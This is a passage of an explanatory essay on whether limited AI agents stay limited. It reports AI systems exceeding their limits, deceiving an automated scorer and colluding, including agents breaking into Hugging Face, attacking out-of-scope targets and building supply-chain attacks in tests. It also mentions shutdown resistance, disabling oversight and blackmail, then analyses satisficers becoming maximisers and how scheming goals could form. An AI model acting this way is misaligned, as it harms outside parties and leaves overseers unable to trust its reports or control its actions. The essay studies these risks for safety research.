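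OpenAI gave access to outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The agents were working on a benchmark that asked them to break into programs. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of these programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, so many agents had tasks they could not complete, and some began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

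Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without using the weakness. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded that a scorer would inspect the record of their work and fail any agent that had reached the flag the wrong way. They spent the next days trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could make a failed attempt look like a legitimate success. On 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others joined in, mostly hoping to find clues about the scorer.

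OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer carrying out the inspection the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. Like the broom with the full cauldron, they had what they needed but kept working because they were unsure of it. Their doubts were serious, though, so they would have kept going even without a drive to eliminate the last fraction of a percent of uncertainty.

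METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their chains of thought. The 100 had all joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons:

| Reason | Attackers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or computing systems to share | 66 |
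| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the attackers were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI agents doing the analysis were often too charitable. Many attackers had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them.

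Agents often wrote during the attack that they were going beyond their task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. Some also questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Exceptions included an agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

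### Agents with nothing to lose

The 100-unit agent from the earlier example cooperated because cooperation gave it a 95% chance of success. When a task is impossible by permitted means, that chance falls to zero, and any chance of success by forbidden means is an improvement, unless the agent gives some weight to the harm or expects a failed attempt to leave it worse off. A cap on the goal protects people by making the agent unwilling to risk what it already has, so it offers little protection when the agent has nothing.

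In the transcripts, agents that had seen their flags illegitimately considered themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. They often volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own runs. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Another agent, with better prospects, decided the opposite. It judged the evidence for its existing answer to be over 90% secure. It estimated that tampering with the scoring would help only in the remaining 5% or so of cases and had a more than 20% chance of spoiling its task. It deleted what it had set up and submitted its answer. A capped agent should do exactly this, but one agent's stated reasoning can't show how common such restraint was.

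Most agents never joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6% of them. If 30% of the tasks were impossible and these were spread evenly, at least 6,000 agents faced one, and at most a fifth of those used the board. These upper limits rest on vague totals, and the investigation covered only agents that had used the board, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what the others did. Contact with other agents seems to have made joining much more likely. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

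### Wanting a good score

One hypothesis is that such agents are fitness-seeking, meaning that they have some motivation centred on doing well in training and evaluation. The simplest is wanting a high score on the current task. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it could plausibly sometimes produce a system that cares about the score.

Passing a scored task is a modest aim. It concerns one result, ends when the scorer has run, and doesn't require vast resources. But it places no limit on the means an agent uses. In the Hugging Face incident, agents pursuing this aim broke into another company's systems within a few days.

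The strongest support for the hypothesis is that the agents tried to make impossible tasks look complete. A system that cared about breaking into the target program would gain nothing from a convincing fake. The agents' deception was also narrowly targeted. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people.

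The agents' generosity is harder to explain as score-seeking. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some gave up large remaining budgets to run experiments for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let the others take the risks. Many of the volunteers thought their own score was already lost, which partly explains their choice. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate. The score-seeking hypothesis could be extended to include wanting everyone's score to be high, but a hypothesis that fits both selfishness and sacrifice predicts much less.

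Fitness-seeking also doesn't fit every case. Posting the speedrun result on GitHub didn't obviously raise any score, and persistence combined with a misread instruction explains it well enough. The two explanations are compatible, since persistence concerns how long a system keeps trying and fitness-seeking concerns what it is trying to get. An experiment that convinced the Hugging Face attackers early on that their flags would count could help separate them. If the attackers were mainly trying to pass, this should have ended the whole campaign. If they were simply persisting with whatever they had started, it might not have. METR could not run such an experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, and the inquiry's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

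### Hacking beyond the range

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had trouble with a cybersecurity evaluation, and reported on 122 runs of it in August. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, says the prompt identified the networks as in scope and named several systems as out of scope. The testers gave the agents live internet access to download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

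The large majority of runs went as the testers intended, but in ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute explained the behaviour as the agent persistently pursuing the objective it was given. The programmer Simon Willison put more weight on the set-up, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in agents with open internet access and no filters. The set-up did give the agents the opportunity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because most runs had the same access and stayed within bounds.

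The agents may also have mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the institute could not determine whether they understood that they were dealing with the real world. If they didn't, the runs are weaker evidence about their willingness to harm anyone. The agents would still be dangerous, since a system that mistakes real companies for part of a test can do the same damage as one that knows they are real and doesn't care.

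### Astra and Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than Sol, in September. As part of its testing, UK AISI simulated the summer's incidents to see whether Astra would also go out of bounds to solve a hard cybersecurity task, and it did. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra wrote malicious code for an out-of-scope open-source project and created fake identities to deceive its developers. This all happened inside the simulation, so no real project was harmed.

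According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was within the scope of the test. These actions included supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people's programs depend on.

Astra's record on ordinary work is better. OpenAI ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, about one for every 1,600 tasks, and 73 by Sol. The flagged cases included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to bypass a production safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions while browsing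 or doing office work.

These results are compatible. Few coding tasks give a model any reason to attack an outsider, but the institute designed its task so that an attack would help. A system may behave better than its predecessor on nearly everything and still do serious damage in the rare situation where misbehaviour would help it. Rare situations also matter more as use grows. At a rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, a system handling a million tasks a day would produce about 600 serious flags a day.

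Critics doubt that the improvement on ordinary work goes very deep. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said in a remark quoted by Transformer that he wasn't encouraged when specific kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate to about zero. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was covering up particular problems one by one without changing the underlying drives. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that Astra's less serious flags were almost exactly as common as Sol's. OpenAI itself names evaluation awareness as a limitation, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

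### Which comparisons isolate capability

None of these comparisons changes capability and keeps everything else the same:

| Comparison | Result | What else may explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models in the shutdown test | The three most capable resisted in 88–95% of runs | Different developers and training, and different readings of the instructions |
| OpenAI's long-running model and earlier ones | Only the new model left its sandbox to post a result | Training for persistence |
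| Mythos 5 and Sol with live internet access | 21% of runs out of bounds, against 3% | Different developers and training |
| Astra and Sol on coding tasks | 34 serious flags, against 73 | Different training, and possibly better recognition of tests |

About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join in, because the investigators could not publish how many copies of each OpenAI had started.

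Comparisons within a single model are more informative, though not about capability. Schlatter's team changed the wording and kept the model fixed, so the fall from 72% to 2% in Grok 4 measures the effect of the instruction. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to train models of different sizes by the same method and give them the same tempting tasks.

### Whether errors become more coherent

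One project did compare sizes within a single family, although it studied errors in general and not dangerous behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the inconsistent part. If the answer is B, a model that picks C every time shows bias, while one that picks A, C and D on different attempts shows variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

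Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family multiple-choice questions, programming repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, with about the same accuracy.

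The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser's steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

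This is evidence against the idea that a machine would pursue an unintended goal with perfect consistency. It is weaker than it sounds, however, because incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. If a larger model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.04 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, even though its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and it behaves less erratically.

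The measure also compares separate runs, so it can't detect purpose within a single run. Suppose a model cheats in a fraction *p* of its runs and should never cheat. With squared errors, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that cheats in 10% of runs therefore counts as 90% incoherent, even if it spends a week planning carefully in each of those runs. Most of the misbehaviour in the 2026 incidents occurred in a small fraction of runs, and some of it was very well organised.

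Groups of agents may be steadier than single ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. They note that averaging is impractical for irreversible actions, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help too. The agents on the message board checked one another's work and rejected one another's theories. METR judged that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

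Errors in long runs aren't always random, and can lead a model to treat a limited goal as an unlimited one. In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models could hold a quantity at a set level, much as a body holds its temperature, where both too much and too little were bad. The models understood the task and often managed it for a while, but some then began pushing the quantity ever higher and seldom recovered. This isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden goal of getting more, because a language model may simply continue a pattern in its own recent output.

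The most important restriction on the hot-mess result, which Hägele and colleagues raise themselves, is that it may not hold where the objective is badly specified. Bias can come from a model that departs from its training objective, or from an objective that departs from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had hardly any of the second kind, since everyone wanted a correct answer. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, this second kind will come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink towards zero. A test that rewards flags from programs that nobody can break into is badly specified in this way.

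## Whether a modest agent stays modest

In the BioBlue experiments, language models that were holding a quantity steady sometimes began pushing it ever higher. An agent might also deliberately give up its limits by rewriting its own program or building another agent to act in its place. Separately, a developer who tries to train a modest system may end up with one whose goals have no limit.

### Sally and the second prize

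Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, from 2011, rests on an inequality. With *U* for the agent's utility and E for an expected value, it says:

E[*U* if a maximiser of *U* exists] ≥ E[*U* if a satisficer of *U* exists]

If a satisficer and a maximiser differ only in how they choose, replacing the satisficer with the maximiser can't lower the expected utility, because the satisficer sometimes passes over the best action. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan, which may be easier for a system that already knows how to rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless somebody has programmed very good rules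 against turning into one.

The inequality doesn't fully support the claim in the post's title. If an agent can meet its threshold by staying a satisficer, staying and changing are both acceptable, and it has no reason to prefer either. It needs to change only if staying a satisficer would leave it below the threshold.

A commenter supplied a case of this kind. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. As a satisficer, she therefore expects

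½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Before the toss, only becoming a maximiser meets the threshold, so Sally rewrites herself.

The threshold alone doesn't require her to accept the 9, since 10 paperclips would also meet it. But if she would refuse the 9 with probability *p*, her expected total is 8.5 + *p*/2, which reaches 9 only when *p* is 1. So if she might accept the 9, she has to change something. The change can be small, since she could resolve to refuse the first prize and otherwise remain a satisficer.

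Another commenter pointed out that an agent which chooses whole strategies, instead of one move at a time, wouldn't need to rewrite itself, because it would already follow the strategy that reaches 9. Armstrong thought this was worse, because such an agent would often behave like a maximiser from the start. In this game it does so only because the threshold equals the best anyone can expect. With a threshold of 8.5, taking the first prize would be good enough.

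Sally's trouble comes from a threshold that is hard to reach. A more capable agent can usually reach a fixed threshold with room to spare, so it has less need to become a maximiser. But it can also become one more easily, and may do so for no particular reason.

### What the definition decides

Several commenters objected that the result depends on how Armstrong defines a satisficer. Sally's limit applies to the average:

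min(E[clips], 9)

A capped maximiser's limit applies to each outcome:

E[min(clips, 9)]

Because the capped maximiser counts 10 paperclips as 9, it expects 8.5 on the game show whether or not it would hold out for the second prize. It would therefore gain nothing by removing its cap.

One commenter objected that Armstrong had placed the agent's contentment outside its utility function, so the agent would treat it as a nuisance and drop it when it could. He compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law only until he can stop it from applying to him. Armstrong replied that the disagreement was about terminology. He said that satisficers as he defined them tend to become maximisers, and that what the commenter called satisficers were already maximisers with a bounded utility function.

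That settles the logical question. The difference between a capped maximiser and a satisficer still matters in practice to a designer, because the two can respond differently to the same chance to rewrite themselves.

### Several ways of being good enough

Armstrong later came to think that the deeper problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button within the next minute. The agent could also reach that threshold by turning itself into a maximiser that would press the button, by rewriting itself as a machine that does nothing except press buttons, or by sending out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button itself.

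Which plan the program picks depends on how it searches. A program that tries simple plans first and stops at the first acceptable one will press the button. A program that picks at random from all the acceptable plans could do almost anything, and the more capable it is, the greater the number of drastic plans it has to pick from.

Becoming a maximiser is also hard to undo, because a maximiser usually expects to lose utility by changing back. Suppose, for illustration, that one acceptable plan in a thousand turns the agent into a maximiser, and that the agent picks among acceptable plans at random. It has a 63% chance of having become a maximiser after 1,000 choices, and a 99.3% chance after 5,000. Tie-breaking that is harmless 999 times in 1,000 would therefore not protect anyone for long from a system that makes thousands of choices a day.

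### A floor and a ceiling

If the problem is that a threshold has no upper limit, a designer might add one. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, another LessWrong post, describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower bound *q* and an upper bound *r*. It generally won't turn itself into a maximiser, because that could take its expected utility above *r*.

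An agent that aims to keep its expected utility between two bounds behaves oddly, because the position of the bounds determines how much it must act like a maximiser. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and the agent sees two numbers drawn at random from that range and chooses one as its utility. It gets 1/2 on average if it picks blindly and 2/3 if it always takes the larger number. An agent with bounds just above and below 1/2 can therefore pick at random, but one with bounds just above and below 2/3 has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser.

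Between these cases, the agent may follow rules that don't correspond to maximising any natural utility function. In the post's example, it takes the larger number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise picks at random. The post gives the average as 19/48, which is too low, because even always picking at random would average 1/2. The correct figure is 25/48, and the error doesn't affect the post's point.

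A doubly bounded satisficer can also have reason to avoid information. If it is choosing between two numbers, aims for an average of 1/2, and always takes the larger number when it can see both, looking would push its average too high. Free information never makes an ordinary maximiser worse off in this way.

The bounds apply to the average, so they don't rule out extreme outcomes. An agent aiming for 1/2 could toss a coin and become a maximiser on heads or a minimiser, which seeks the lowest possible utility, on tails. If the maximiser would bring its utility close to 1 and the minimiser close to 0, the average is 1/2. The post says only that the agent doesn't turn into a maximiser directly, and doesn't present the design as useful.

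### Keeping the cap and building a helper

A maximiser with capped utility has a firmer reason to stay as it is. It would judge the removal of its cap of 9 paperclips by its current utility function, under which a tenth paperclip adds no value. An uncapped version would also take risks such as giving up 20 certain paperclips for a 90% chance of a million, which would lower expected utility by 0.9 under the capped function.

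This protects the agent's own goal, but the agent could still build something dangerous to achieve it. One of Armstrong's commenters thought this was the real problem with satisficers, because a simple way to meet a limited goal is often to build a "minion" that gathers resources and maximises, and the minion may continue after the original goal is met. Another noted that a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous enough, even if it weren't a maximiser.

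Suppose the capped agent has a 99% chance of making its nine paperclips by hand and otherwise ends up with none. It values that plan at 8.91. A self-copying factory would have a 99.9% chance of delivering at least nine, which is worth 8.99, so the agent builds the factory. The factory then makes billions more. The agent values neither the extra paperclips nor whatever the factory destroys, so it has no reason to add an off switch unless the factory threatens the first nine.

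The agent gains only 0.08 from the factory. A slight dislike of damage would outweigh that gain, as long as it also covered damage done by the agent's creations. If a rule covered only what the agent does directly, the factory would still be the better plan.

A modest agent may have another reason to hesitate before building a strong successor. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how to point an AI at a goal robustly enough to carry over to superintelligence. The agent would face the same difficulty, and a successor with the wrong goal might melt down the nine paperclips for their steel. This risk would restrain the agent only until it became better than we are at giving machines goals.

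### Reasoning a way out of caution

Thornley and MacAskill ask in *Risk-Averse AIs* whether an AI might reason its way out of being cautious. They favour constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already owns. In their running example, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. A sophisticated system might decide that this preference is silly and drop it.

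One reply is that the agent's preferences have none of the usual defects. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, so nobody can drain its resources through a cycle of trades, as they could with a traveller who prefers city A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Two further arguments against risk aversion fail. The first is that an agent which will face the same favourable gamble many times should accept it every time, because its wins and losses will even out. The second applies the same reasoning to many copies of an agent that each face the gamble once. An example is a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The table shows the sure sum that each of two risk-averse agents would find as good as the gambles. One agent is the square-root agent from the paperclip gamble, starting with no money. The other has the utility function from Thornley and MacAskill's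 example, 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars.

| Number of choices | Total from taking the sure $40s | Worth of the gambles to the square-root agent | Worth of the gambles with constant absolute risk aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $40 | $25 | $38 |
| 2 | $80 | $73 | $76 |
| 3 | $120 | $126 | $114 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $4,987 | $3,799 |

The square-root agent refuses one gamble but accepts three together. It could therefore stop being cautious in individual choices once it realised that more were coming. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion values a set of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values, so if it refuses one gamble, it refuses any number of them.

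If copies of an AI tried to seize power, they would probably succeed or fail together, which would make them even more cautious. If a single coin flip determined the outcome of all hundred gambles, the agent in the last column would value them at only $69.

If an AI already has these risk-averse preferences, the argument removes some of its reasons to change them. Thornley and MacAskill grant that a real AI could only approximate such preferences. They add that revising its preferences wouldn't remove its computational limits, so those limits are unlikely to lead it to revise them. But training might leave larger inconsistencies, such as caution about money and recklessness about computing power. An AI that noticed this inconsistency would have a reason to revise its preferences, and the argument doesn't establish which of the two attitudes it would keep.

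### Whether trained laziness would last

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about training. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they grant that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in many small steps to improve its score, could produce a language model that talks and behaves like a lazy person, and that might even turn down invitations to build a dangerous servant. Developers could also penalise the model for working hard on easy problems or for persisting with problems that take too much effort. But they predict that all this would be only a "surface patch" in a much more capable system that has begun to reflect on and modify itself.

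Whether a lazy person would build a harder-working servant depends on how much work that takes. If a daily chore takes an hour and the servant takes 1,000 hours to build, it takes almost three years to recover the time spent building it. If greater capability cuts the building time to ten hours, it takes ten days. A lazy system with a single one-hour job would build the servant only if building it took less than an hour. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if that took little enough effort.

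A system has a reason to use a servant only if it minimises its own effort but not effort made on its behalf. It would have no such reason if it minimised both, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would find a rule with that extra condition.

The prediction is hard to test because it concerns systems more capable than today's. It would be much less convincing if developers trained a limit into a weak model and the limit held, without repairs, as the same training method produced much stronger ones. The test would have to give the models chances to hand work to an agent without the limit, or to edit their own instructions. A limit that failed as soon as someone rephrased the question would support the prediction.

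The closest experiments concern risk aversion rather than laziness. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse AI, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as though the description were always in their input. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on multiple-choice questions about gambles. They then changed the form of the questions, for example by burying the decision in a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely".

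On the two Qwen models, training on the best descriptions produced the desired choice in 90% and 95% of cases across four such changes, compared with 46% to 57% for direct training. On the Gemma models, direct training did at least as well. When the researchers asked the models to allocate money freely instead of choosing from a menu, the directly trained models often filled in the answer template from their training and staked the whole budget on the gamble. In those cases, direct training had only patched surface behaviour. But the largest Gemma model, trained on a description, was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution.

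These results suggest that how deep a trained limit goes depends on the training method, which is some evidence against the view that every such limit is superficial. The experiments didn't test the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because the gambles were hypothetical and the models couldn't change themselves. The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This shows that training one limit can change another, even if a shorter horizon might be welcome in a system meant to be modest.

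Some models also become more risk-averse as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared models' attitudes to gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and roughly 15% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol went from no risk aversion to about 8%, while two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that the leading models may be copying people, who also become more cautious when more money is at stake.

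So the limit tightened where one might have feared it would weaken. It is still loose, because a gamble worth $10 million on average would be worth about $8.5 million to the most cautious of these models. The researchers also warn against judging a model's attitude to risk from its choices at one scale, as a fund manager might by testing it with a small sum before handing over the whole portfolio.

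### How short tasks could produce long goals

Developers mostly train AI systems on tasks that end. On the behavioural selection model, a way of predicting what motives training will produce, a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that scores well. Different motives can cause the same behaviour, and training that looks only at behaviour can't tell them apart. Imagine a system that gets five minutes to solve a maths problem:

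| What the system is after | Its score on the problem | What it does if it has resources to spare afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This problem solved within the five minutes | High | Nothing |
| This problem solved, however long it takes | High | Keeps checking, if it has any doubt |
| As many problems solved as possible, ever | High | Gathers more resources |
| Something unrelated, which it can pursue only by passing training | High | Pursues that instead |

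Fitness-seeking belongs in the table too, because it would also earn a high score.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems would fake good behaviour in training. Carlsmith asks how a system could end up caring about what happens after an "episode", the period whose results training directly rewards or penalises. He thinks goals may not come with time limits by default. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for the system to learn, and a five-minute deadline doesn't necessarily make it stop caring about the problem in the sixth minute.

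On the other hand, training does not directly reward looking further ahead, and it penalises a system that sacrifices the present task for the future. Carlsmith imagines a system that has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The system would score badly, and training would push it away from such behaviour.

Developers can add to that pressure. When training a system to collect gold coins, they can offer it more coins after the episode in exchange for fewer now, and penalise it for accepting. This works best before the system understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a system that wants coins for all time may refuse the trade because it expects developers to alter it if it accepts.

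The order in which a system learns things could therefore decide whether its goal stays short-term. Thornley and MacAskill hope to use this by teaching risk aversion early. They cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues as a sign that risk aversion is quick to learn. In it, GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from a single pass through 32 examples. They concede that an AI that was already ambitious and hiding it could go through the same training and rebel later.

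Carlsmith also notes that a system may not measure time as its developers do. It might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks or keystrokes, but that limit would do little to restrict how far into the future its concerns may run. He counts this as a reason to expect goals with somewhat longer time horizons.

Carlsmith also considers whether training might give a system longer-term goals because a system with such goals would play along with training and score well. Gradient descent would have to reach those goals in tiny steps, each of which improved the score. Carlsmith doubts that such a path usually exists. He compares the task to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small changes can add up to are unreliable.

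### Whether persistence leads to ambition

In February 2026, Jemal Young asked on LessWrong, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* Young suggested that such goals could come from training on tasks that have no end, and from rewards that keep accumulating without a finishing point or a penalty for taking longer. Young thought a system was very unlikely to develop an open-ended goal internally while doing limited tasks, because the goal would have to outperform simpler habits in training and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

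The broom carries on because it still has some doubt. Young dismissed this reason because current models don't seem to work at reducing their uncertainty. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later is only a partial counterexample, because the agents that already held correct flags had good reason to doubt that the flags would count.

One reply to Young was that today's models stop only because they lose track of long tasks, and that a more capable system with the same values would behave like a maximiser. OpenAI's long-running model fits the first claim, since it kept going where earlier models would have stopped, but it did so only to publish a single post, which isn't maximising behaviour.

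Soares goes further, holding that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" to mean only that a system keeps returning to some target whatever gets in its way, and makes no claim about feelings. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises, and a system that switched targets at each one would never finish. He adds that the target needn't be the one the developers trained for. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they use birth control.

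If Soares is right, any system that is excellent at long projects will also try to overcome obstacles, and an attempt to shut it down may be one of them. But a system can stubbornly pursue a small goal, just as a plumber may try six ways of fixing a leak and still go home when the leak stops. Soares's argument gives a reason to expect capable systems to be persistent, but open-ended goals need a further explanation. His second claim could provide it, since a mix of half-intended wants may well include one that nothing satisfies.

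According to another reply to Young, a capable mind that didn't care about things broadly would be very unnatural. For example, a person who discovered that our world was a simulation would care whether somebody switched off the computer running it, though nothing in evolution or upbringing had prepared them for the question. On the same view, minds are rarely indifferent between two options, because some consideration nearly always favours one of them.

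The example shows that values can apply in situations that training didn't cover, but it uses people, whose values were already broad. The point about indifference is harder to dismiss, because training probably rarely produces an agent that is exactly indifferent. However, a very slight preference matters only if the agent gives up almost nothing by acting on it.

### Narrow values that become broad

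Training may leave a system with various habits and preferences, none of them very ambitious. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how these could become more ambitious. An agent systematises its values when it starts to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Utilitarians, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. A child who likes winning games may similarly grow up to want large achievements.

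In Ngo's example, an AI starts with curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources, and merges them into a desire for power over the world. He also gives a hopeful version, in which obedience and human morality merge into a desire to do what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. This merging is a compromise between simplifying the AI's values and keeping the old ones, and it might not happen until the AI meets a situation unlike anything in its training.

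A commenter asked why an agent that cares about *X*, *Y* and *Z* would switch to caring about *W* just because *W* summarises them. The commenter argued that the agent might use *W* as a shortcut, but would keep checking the results against *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Ngo replied that the original values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, or even what they mean in a new case. He added that a capable mind will tend to repair parts of its thinking that don't make sense. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because people with conflicting values still act by following whichever value is stronger at the time.

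The repair needn't remove a system's limits, even if Ngo is right about it. Suppose developers train a system on thousands of jobs, each with its own deadline and budget. "Get jobs done" and "Do what people ask, within the limits they set" are both simpler than a list of all those jobs, but only the second keeps the limits. Which goal the system would settle on depends on what else it has learned and how often training made the limits matter.

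Ngo also describes the opposite process, concretisation, in which a broad value narrows. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource available in its later training. By the same reasoning, long training on small tasks might erode a broad ambition that the system has no chance to act on. Ngo expects AIs to systematise less than people do, because they have more capacity and data than a human brain and so less need for simplicity. He acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

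Much of the disagreement about training is about which goals are simple. Yudkowsky and Soares think laziness is complicated because it needs several separate conditions. Thornley and MacAskill think their risk-averse utility function, 1 − e^(−*αw*), is only slightly more complicated than plain *w*. An agent with that function wouldn't need a separate rule against reckless successors, because it would judge a successor's gambles by the same formula as its own. But a short formula may still be hard for a neural network to learn, and Thornley and MacAskill admit that they can only guess how the formal measures of simplicity would rank the two kinds of AI.

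### What customers want

Developers may not try very hard to keep goals limited. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we just make it lazy?* that users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests, and companies don't want it to be lazy about holding users' attention or thinking more clearly.

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to give AI systems long-term goals, such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year's time. Developers could train a system on episodes that last that long, or use short episodes designed to make it plan far ahead. He thinks either method would make goals that outlast training more likely. Such goals may also arise without developers intending them. In *Goals Without Authors*, the AI safety organisation LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for agent-like behaviour that emerges without anyone designing it. LawZero attributes cases of models disabling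 oversight or resorting to blackmail to this kind of agency.

A customer can also give a modest agent an ambitious goal. One reply to Young's question predicts that people will tell a capable AI to go out into the world and make things great for them. A system whose only aim was to follow instructions well would then have an open-ended goal for as long as the instruction applied.

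## Designs that limit how hard a system optimises

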